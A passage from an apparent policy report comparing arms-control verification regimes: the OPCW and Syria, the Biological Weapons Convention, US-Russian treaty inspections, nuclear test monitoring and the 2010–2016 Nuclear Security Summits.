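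OPCW staff soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. They have raised 26 issues since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that over 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

The Syrian government also kept using chemical weapons. Its helicopters dropped chlorine cylinders on towns, and its aircraft dropped sarin on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017 and the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. The OPCW's fact-finders could report whether an attack had happened, but they had no mandate to name the attacker. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN team to identify those responsible, and the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017.

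Members then moved the job into the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. At a special conference in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to set up an attribution team. In 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out the attacks on Ltamenah, and the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 members suspended its right to vote and hold office by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The penalty was trivial for a government fighting for survival, though no member had received one like it before, according to Newsday.

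Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The attribution team entered Syria for the first time in February 2025, seven years after members created it. In November 2025 the director-general told members that Assad's government had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of its declaration (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session*, 2025). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*.

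Inspection is hard even when the government cooperates. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that they had disappeared. Syrian officials said somebody had removed them a month earlier and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. In March, fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave the country for several weeks. Still, the Syrian state news agency reported that in August they verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs found in May, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

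The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Under the 2021 decision, Syria first had to complete everything members had asked of it, and in late May it had completed none of it. But members had changed the rule in November 2025 so that the Council could take progress into account. The change was probably sensible, since the suspension was a penalty for Assad's conduct and the new government needed help.

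Syria is a poor example of inspection as a deterrent. The inspectors knew within about a year that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the missing weapons until the government fell. They did, however, spend a decade recording what Syria had failed to explain, so in 2025 they already knew which sites to visit and what to ask. A series of summits would probably not have kept 26 technical questions open for that long.

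A budget shortfall now threatens that continuity. In November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget, and its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, including trips to Syria (The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). As of October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to a weapons expert quoted there. One member's late dues may force the OPCW to stop work in Syria just when it has access.

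### Accusations against Russia

Russia is a harder test than Syria because it is a powerful founding member. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain asked the OPCW for help, and the organization's laboratories confirmed which poison was used but did not identify who had made it. The following year members added Novichoks to Schedule 1, the first time they had extended the lists, and Russia accepted the change.

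In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that epibatidine, a frog toxin, had killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in a Russian prison two years earlier. Russia rejected the charge in a formal note to the OPCW (Meduza, *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note*, 2026). The OPCW's director-general confirmed that killing with a toxin counts as use of a chemical weapon. The Czech Republic (2026) backed a request for clarification, a procedure in which one member questions another and waits for an answer.

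Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of chemical attacks during the war in Ukraine. The OPCW has sent three missions at Ukraine's request, and all three confirmed CS, a tear gas, in samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected near the front. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. States must declare their tear gas, but the OPCW does not routinely inspect it.

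The OPCW's director-general reminded members in March 2026 that the attribution team's mandate covers only Syria, and that they must decide whether to extend it to another country (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Regarding allegations from Sudan, he added that his staff have no authority to act on their own initiative.

Members have voted Russia off the Executive Council. Russia fell one vote short of the 66 it needed in 2023, and its support shrank to 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Russia remains a full member of the OPCW with a vote in the annual conference, so the loss is very small, though embarrassing for a country that once had the world's largest declared stockpile.

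### The biological treaty

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty provides no means of checking that they comply. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. Only Russia has ever lodged such a complaint, in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected its request for an investigation, with only Russia and China voting in favor.

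Members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet roughly every five years for a review conference, which decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. In 1986 they agreed to exchange annual returns on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, and in 1991 they added biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. Nobody checks the returns, and there is no penalty for failing to send one. About 44% of members sent one in 2010, and the share has risen to a little over half in recent years. The treaty had no permanent staff until 2006, when members set up a support unit of three people. They added a fourth in 2022. The unit organises meetings and collects the returns, but it has no power to verify anything.

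The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official copies, but it broke the treaty on a huge scale. About a year after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Moscow blamed tainted meat. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaching the treaty, but no international body had the right to visit the plant or examine the dead.

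The outside world learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors, beginning in 1989 with Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the Russian military never opened its main laboratories, and the visits had gradually stopped by the mid-1990s. Nobody has verified that the programme ended, and Russia now denies that it was ever illegal.

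### The protocol that failed

These revelations led members to negotiate an inspection system. Talks began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. This would have created an organisation like the OPCW, with compulsory declarations, random visits to declared laboratories and investigations when a member suspected a breach.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and told the other governments that no amendment could make it acceptable. The United States argued that the visits would not catch cheats, because a weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory use the same equipment. It also said that inspectors might expose its biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets, and that the protocol would weaken controls on exports. In December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference was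 suspended for a year.

The argument that inspectors would not catch cheats was serious, and some supporters of the protocol agreed that visits could bring more openness but not proof. The worry about biodefence looked different after The New York Times revealed in September that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could have made germs for weapons. Officials called the work defensive, but it gave Washington a reason to keep inspectors out that had little to do with whether they would catch anyone else. Several other governments also had doubts about the draft, and the American refusal spared them from voting on it.

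For the next 21 years members hardly discussed verification. The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, which has been negotiating since. By August 2026 delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft includes proposals for two bodies, one to give scientific advice and one to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. Delegates were still deciding what future discussions of verification might cover. They have five working days left, in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding."

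### How well the pair matches

The chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors, led to the verified destruction of 72,300 tonnes of weapons, while the biological weapons treaty, which has none, failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspectors alone do not explain the difference, because the two kinds of weapon differ in ways that affected both the choice of treaty and the outcome.

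Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones. A country needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war with it, which means large plants and deliveries of unusual ingredients. But bacteria multiply, so a state can destroy all but one vial of its stock and grow the rest back in weeks. Inspectors therefore have no threshold comparable to the "significant quantity" that the IAEA uses for plutonium.

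Verification is harder for biological weapons but still possible, as inspections in Iraq showed after the 1991 war. UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. Ordinary bookkeeping can therefore expose a biological programme, but in Iraq it took four years and powers of access that no treaty has given to anyone.

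Governments also doubted that biological weapons were of much use. Germs take days to make people ill, drift with the wind and may infect the attacker's own troops. President Richard Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, before serious negotiations on the treaty began. Britain had proposed separating the two weapons largely because a chemical ban would need inspectors and take longer, whereas states might accept a biological ban without them. The biological treaty lacks inspectors partly because its negotiators thought little was at stake. Timing also mattered, because the Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections in 1972 but had begun to accept them by the late 1980s.

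Known breaches are a poor measure of success too. Inspectors find violations that would otherwise stay hidden, which may make the chemical treaty look worse than the biological one. The biological treaty has the better record on use in war. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining the chemical convention, while there is no confirmed case of a member of the biological treaty using biological weapons in war after joining. Few people would credit this to the biological treaty's support unit in Geneva, and the limited military value of biological weapons is a likelier reason.

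The two treaties can be compared more closely within Russia, which inherited both arsenals in the same years and under the same president. It declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them in front of inspectors, but it never gave a full account of its biological programme. The chemical treaty came with foreign money and a body that could certify the result, and the biological treaty had neither. This is some evidence that the inspectorate made a difference, but it is weakened by two facts. Russia already wanted to be rid of its old chemical shells, which were dangerous and expensive, and it never declared the Novichoks.

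The evidence suggests only that an inspectorate helps willing states prove they have disarmed and makes a false declaration harder to maintain. Neither treaty stopped a government that was determined to cheat. Syria's government lied for eleven years, but inspectors publicly said so throughout, whereas the Soviet programme continued for about as long after Sverdlovsk without any official body examining the evidence.

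Comparing the two treaties also suggests that inspectors are very hard to add later. Members of the biological treaty have failed to add them in more than fifty years, while OPCW members gave their existing inspectors the job of naming attackers at a single special conference in 2018, despite 24 votes against. This is partly because the OPCW can decide by a two-thirds majority, whereas the biological treaty's members work by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked a similar change there.

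## US–Russian arsenals and nuclear testing, inspected treaties and uninspected pledges

The IAEA and the OPCW employ international inspectors, but the United States and Russia, which own almost nine-tenths of the world's nuclear weapons, sent their own officials to count each other's missiles. They also withdrew thousands of weapons and stopped nuclear test explosions based only on public promises. Inspected treaties can therefore be compared with uninspected pledges between the same two countries.

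### From Reykjavik to the factory gate

President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and seriously discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. They could not agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine American research on missile defence to the laboratory and Reagan refused. But in two days they settled most of a narrower deal on intermediate-range missiles, and Gorbachev accepted the principle of inspection on Soviet soil. In December 1987 they signed the resulting INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

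Disputes over inspection had delayed this treaty since the start of the decade. Earlier agreements limited missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count, but this one covered missiles on mobile launchers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the United States first demanded access to almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same visits to its own factories. In the second round of talks, it asked for permanent monitoring of a single Soviet plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there.

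Soviet political leaders reversed their country's opposition to inspection. According to Coe and Vaynman, they concluded that their military opposed it largely to hide waste and incompetence. Gorbachev had the power to overrule the general staff, which an inspectorate would not have had.

By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. A joint commission handled disputes. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Two meetings of the commission did not resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors might have missed the missile, since they could visit only declared sites.

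### How New START worked

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited strategic weapons, the long-range ones each country would use against the other's territory. The figures below are what the two governments themselves declared in the first exchange of data and the last one in which both took part.

| | Limit | US, Feb 2011 | Russia, Feb 2011 | US, Sept 2022 | Russia, Sept 2022 |
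|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 659 | 540 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 | 759 |

Russia was already below two of the three limits when the treaty took effect. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow treaty, at least for Russia, and a clear case of selection, since Russia accepted limits it mostly met already. The warhead limit was also looser than it looks, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

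The treaty's main achievement was to let each side know what the other had. Twice a year each government declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the two exchanged 1,800 such notifications in the first year, including one each time a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. They also shared measurements from up to five missile test flights a year.

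Each side could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year. Eight were for weapons that were not deployed, for example to confirm that the other side had converted or scrapped them. The other ten, called Type One, took place at working bases. The inspectors named the base only after landing in the country. The hosts then had to declare how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design as long as the number remained obvious, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

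Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose Russia had 500 deployed missiles and put an undeclared extra warhead on 50 of them. American inspectors choosing at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them in a year. If only five missiles had extra warheads, the chance would fall to about 10%. The inspections could catch a large breach fairly soon but would probably miss one too small to change the military balance.

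The two governments took questions to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where their delegations met at least twice a year. Much of its work was dull, such as *Agreement Number 1* (2012), which dealt with how to demonstrate the equipment for playing back missile test data. Russia also complained there that it could not confirm that some American bombers and submarine launch tubes no longer had a nuclear role. If one side developed a new kind of strategic weapon, the other could raise it there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019).

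The commission had a continuing mandate but no staff or budget of its own, and it met only when both governments attended. It was therefore not a standing body in the way the IAEA is.

### From the pandemic to expiry

Inspectors carried out 328 inspections before March 2020, when the two governments paused them because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In 2021 the presidents extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed, but in August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, and it called off a commission meeting due that November. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He argued that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026)).

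Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and then withheld its own data as a countermeasure. Washington asked for an emergency session of the commission, and Russia refused. The commission had no staff to keep American questions open, as the OPCW's staff had done with questions about Syria.

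After that, the limits seem to have roughly held without verification. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. Russia's last declaration had put it one warhead below the limit. The United States could still see silos and submarines by satellite, but it could not see how many warheads a missile carried, which inspectors used to check.

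In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump made no formal response, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, given China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller, at an estimated 600 or so warheads against some 4,000 each for the United States and Russia (Geo News' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*).

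Little has replaced New START. On the day it expired, the American and Russian armed forces agreed to resume a high-level dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. A 1988 agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches did not depend on New START. Each country could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles fairly quickly, and neither now has to tell the other. Pavel Podvig, a UN researcher quoted in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, thought that "the real loss will be a loss of transparency."

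Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said their declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three to communicate in a crisis (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

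The leaders also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," a statement whose value has depended on what governments did next. Reagan and Gorbachev first made it in Geneva in 1985 and signed a nuclear arms treaty two years later. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The promises of 1991

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are the best case for pledges without verification. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up with thousands of short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons spread across its republics. A treaty would have taken years. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and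 take tactical weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev responded eight days later with very similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

The withdrawals were fast. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea by the end of 1991, and in July 1992 Bush announced that the worldwide withdrawal was complete. It covered about 2,000 ground-based weapons and several hundred naval ones, though American aircraft bombs stayed in Europe. The last tactical weapons in the other Soviet republics had reached Russia by May 1992. New START was a much smaller job, but its text took about a year to negotiate, and the parties had seven more to meet its limits.

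Destruction was slower and much harder to track. The United States finished dismantling its artillery shells in 2003. Russia reported in 2000 that it had nearly finished destroying its ground forces' warheads, but American officials have since accused it of keeping some. Russia says it has cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters, but it never declared how many weapons it had in 1991, and outside estimates range from roughly 12,000 to over 21,000. A three-quarters cut would leave about 3,000 weapons on the lowest estimate and more than 5,000 on the highest. Most American estimates of Russia's current tactical arsenal are between 1,000 and 2,000, so either Russia cut more than it claims or one of the figures is wrong.

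Nobody can resolve this, because the pledges included no starting figures, common definitions or site visits. A tactical warhead is also small enough to move by lorry, and it looks the same from a satellite whether it is awaiting destruction or use.

The pledges worked as well as they did because both sides wanted to keep them. American commanders had little use for artillery shells that would have exploded in a newly united Germany, and Moscow was afraid of losing control of its weapons. The gain from cheating (g in the deterrence inequality) was therefore low and perhaps negative. Inspectors would have added little to the withdrawal, but they would have been useful later, when Russia recovered and began to value tactical weapons again. By then, no agreement provided for inspections.

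### Three inspections or seven

Governments have made similar promises about nuclear testing. In the first, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of American dealings with rivals, records that the moratorium lasted nearly three years, across two US presidencies. The Soviet Union broke it by resuming tests in September 1961.

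Negotiators kept returning to underground tests. Instruments abroad could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but seismologists could not always tell an underground one from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. In 1960 it proposed 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The next year the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies" (Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*).

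Khrushchev revived the offer of two or three inspections in December 1962, believing that an American negotiator had told the Soviet side that two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure the negotiator had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy offered precautions to prevent inspectors from spying on their way to a site, as long as they could confirm that they had reached the right place. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary in general and that he was allowing a few visits only for the sake of agreement.

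By April 1963 the Americans and British had lowered their demand to seven inspections a year. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested spreading a quota over several years in a joint letter, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), so that the West could save inspections for a year when it saw suspicious activity. A newspaper report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

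The difference between three and seven inspections had some technical significance. Suppose 50 tremors a year remain unexplained and five of them are secret tests. Three inspections chosen at random would have about a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have about 55%. Choosing sites well would raise both figures. But no calculation could determine whether 28% was too low or 55% was enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also had not agreed on how an inspection would work or where to put automatic seismic stations.

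On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections. Harriman then proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where no inspectors were needed. The American, British and Soviet governments initialled it ten days later, and it took effect on 10 October (U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*). Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty quickly in order to isolate China, so the argument over the number of inspections may not have been the only obstacle.

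The partial ban has no secretariat, no inspectors and no regular meetings, but it has been in force for over sixty years. It is probably the strongest counterexample to the idea that a commitment needs a standing body. But it did not solve the larger problem of nuclear testing itself, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and continued them for nearly three decades.

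### A monitoring network for a treaty not in force

Governments adopted a complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine of these ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. So far 179 countries have ratified the treaty, most recently Tonga (The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026)).

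In November 1996, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna. The commission has its own staff and an annual budget of around $130 million, and it has built almost all of the treaty's monitoring system, which is planned to have 337 facilities. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, and laboratories analyse the samples. The data go to Vienna, where analysts work out when and where each event happened and send the results to every signatory.

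North Korea's nuclear tests have been the network's hardest public trial. The first, in October 2006, was weaker than a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the network was only partly built, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, more than 7,000 km away, detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a nuclear test. The network also registered all five later tests within hours, but it found no radioactive gas after the 2009 test, and gas from the 2013 test took 55 days to reach a station in Japan.

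The commission in Vienna monitors and supplies evidence, but it does not verify compliance, because governments decide what the evidence means. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force and only if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council vote in favour. By contrast, a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

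The network also has a lower limit on the size of explosion it can identify. A tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and very small explosions may leave no distinctive trace. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test of this kind in June 2020. The commission said its stations had recorded two very small tremors at the time, too weak to identify the cause. China denies the accusation.

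In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the plans involved no nuclear explosions. Experts warned that full American tests would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge (Losey, *Experts*, 2025). Russia had revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty to match the American position, and its foreign ministry said in September 2026 that it would keep its moratorium unless the United States or another signatory carried out a real test (Noticias Latam, *Amenaza directa a la moratoria*, 2026). That autumn the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test and learn to recognise one (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

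So far the record is good for a ban that has no legal force. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature. It is harder to say how much the monitoring network contributed. The large nuclear powers had already learned most of what they needed from earlier tests and could rely on computer simulation, while North Korea tested six times knowing it would be detected. The network's likeliest effects are to deter other countries that might test if they thought they could hide it, and to reassure the large powers that none of the others is secretly running a large testing programme.

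### When states let inspectors in

Inspectors who can see enough to prove compliance may also see enough to help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman built a model of this problem, in which one state might secretly arm and the other might watch it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and G the gain from having the new weapons compared with having no deal. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheat loses if others find out, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes the effort. Leaving out their discount for future gains, the state keeps the deal if

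[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss, since the cheater loses S if the weapons appear or if monitors catch the effort first. If λ is 20%, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 15, monitors have to catch at least 50% of attempts. If the weapons are quicker to build and λ is 30%, with the other values unchanged, monitors have to catch about 90%.

Access also has a ceiling, beyond which the watching state would gain more by using what it has learned, in an attack or an arms race, than by keeping the deal. Suppose that in this example the ceiling is the access needed to catch 70% of attempts. Then a deal on the slower weapons is possible anywhere between 50% and 70%, but for the faster ones no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If satellites and spies can catch enough attempts from outside, inspectors are unnecessary and the ceiling does not matter.

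This accounts for a surprising range of cases:

| What governments wanted to limit | Could rivals check from outside? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, shipyards were easy to watch | Treaties without inspectors |
| Armies and air forces, same period | No, civilian factories could switch to warplanes | No agreement |
| Underground tests, 1963 | Not reliably | The partial ban left them out |
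| Missiles in silos, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | SALT I, without inspectors |
| Mobile missiles, 1987 | No | INF Treaty, with restricted inspections |

Governments can resist inspection to hide weakness as well as strength. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain opposed inspection between the wars because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and a minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard." In Iraq after 1991, inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also protected him, and the CIA was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq blocked those visits although it had given up the weapons, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence that it still had them.

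New START fits the argument both while it worked and when it collapsed. Visits to declared bases with covered warheads revealed little that satellites had not, so inspections carried little risk in peacetime. Once the United States was arming Ukraine, which had begun to strike Russian bomber bases, Russia had more reason to fear what American inspectors might learn there. It also had an obvious motive to use the inspections as leverage over Ukraine. The theory cannot separate these two motives, because a government can claim to fear spies whatever its real reason for avoiding inspection. Coe and Vaynman rely on internal records to show what officials really believed, and the records for 2023 are not open.

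The theory also explains whether states make a deal better than it explains how long the deal lasts. Soviet leaders changed their estimate of the danger between 1983 and 1987, although their missile industry became no less secret. A later leader could reverse that change.

An independent inspectorate could get around the problem by having full access but telling the rival only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman count this as an advantage of third-party monitors, provided both sides trust them. But the CIA reportedly used the UN inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence and contact plotters, which gave every later government with secrets, innocent or not, a good reason to refuse inspections.

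## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

Nuclear security, unlike IAEA safeguards, means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. Governments have always treated it as a domestic matter, and they are as reluctant to reveal how they guard this material as they are to admit inspectors to their missile bases. No binding standard specifies how well they must guard a site, and no international inspector checks. From 2010 to 2016, leaders held a series of summits to try to improve nuclear security. Because the series has a clear start and end, it is probably the best test of what a summit process achieves while it runs and what remains afterwards.

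President Obama proposed the first summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009, where he also set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Terrorists could not realistically enrich uranium themselves, but they might build a crude bomb if they stole enough highly enriched uranium. Research reactors at universities and institutes around the world ran on this material, often with poor security. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) reports that more than 50 countries once held weapons-usable uranium or plutonium.

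### House gifts and gift baskets

Leaders met in Washington in April 2010, in Seoul in March 2012, in The Hague in March 2014 and in Washington again on 31 March and 1 April 2016. Forty-seven countries came to the first meeting, and 53 took part in the process overall. The leaders discussed only civil nuclear material, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* notes, although armed forces hold about 83% of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

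Each summit produced a communiqué that every participant had to accept, so the text was cautious. American officials wanted the 2016 version to affirm that leaders have a responsibility for nuclear security they cannot delegate. According to Tobey's *Descending From the Summit* (2016), negotiators reduced this to "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

The hosts asked each leader to bring a specific national pledge, or "house gift". Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium. From 2012, groups of willing countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", which did not need everybody's consent. In one of the most ambitious, 35 governments promised in 2014 to write the IAEA's voluntary security guidelines into their national rules. China, India and Jordan joined later.

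Governments reported on their progress at the next summit. Before Seoul they rejected a common form for these reports, so each government decided what to include. Senior officials known as sherpas met between summits to prepare the next one, and much of the useful work happened at their level. Anne Harrington, an American nuclear official whom Tobey cites, observed that when a leader had to learn about nuclear security, the minister and the ministry had to learn about it first.

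Tobey, a former American official in this field, points out that nuclear security suits voluntary pledges unusually well. A country that guards its uranium better is safer whatever its neighbours do, while one that disarms alone may be weaker. In the deterrence inequality, the gain from breaking a nuclear security pledge (g) is only the money and trouble saved, so even a small loss (L) can outweigh it. The summits created a small loss on a known date, because a leader would be embarrassed to arrive with nothing to announce. Gary Samore, who managed the summits during Obama's first term, thought their main value was to create "an action forcing event."

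The summits benefited from leaders' desire to be seen with Obama. In 24 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed, confidence in the American president rose by an average of more than 38 points between 2008 and 2009.

### Who counted the results

In *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016), the White House, as host, reported that governments made over 260 national pledges at the first three summits and had carried out more than three-quarters of them by the fourth, where they made nearly 90 more. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 commitments across the four summits, an average of 18 per country. The totals probably differ so much because nobody had defined what counted as a commitment. The country profiles in the larger count include finished work, such as Algeria's master's degree in nuclear security, as well as promises.

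Both counts rely heavily on what the pledging governments said about themselves. Kutchesfahani and colleagues drew mainly on the national progress reports and sent their drafts to embassies for comment. They recorded which countries had joined each gift basket, but not how far those countries had carried it out. *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation* (Cann 2012) had tracked the first round of pledges mostly from published sources, a more independent method that cannot show much about what happens inside nuclear sites.

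The three-quarters figure also weights every pledge equally. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016* (2016), which summarises national reports, includes Armenia's two-week visit from IAEA advisers and Australia's plan to host an emergency exercise called Kangaroo Harbour. Such steps are useful, but a government can take them without giving anything up.

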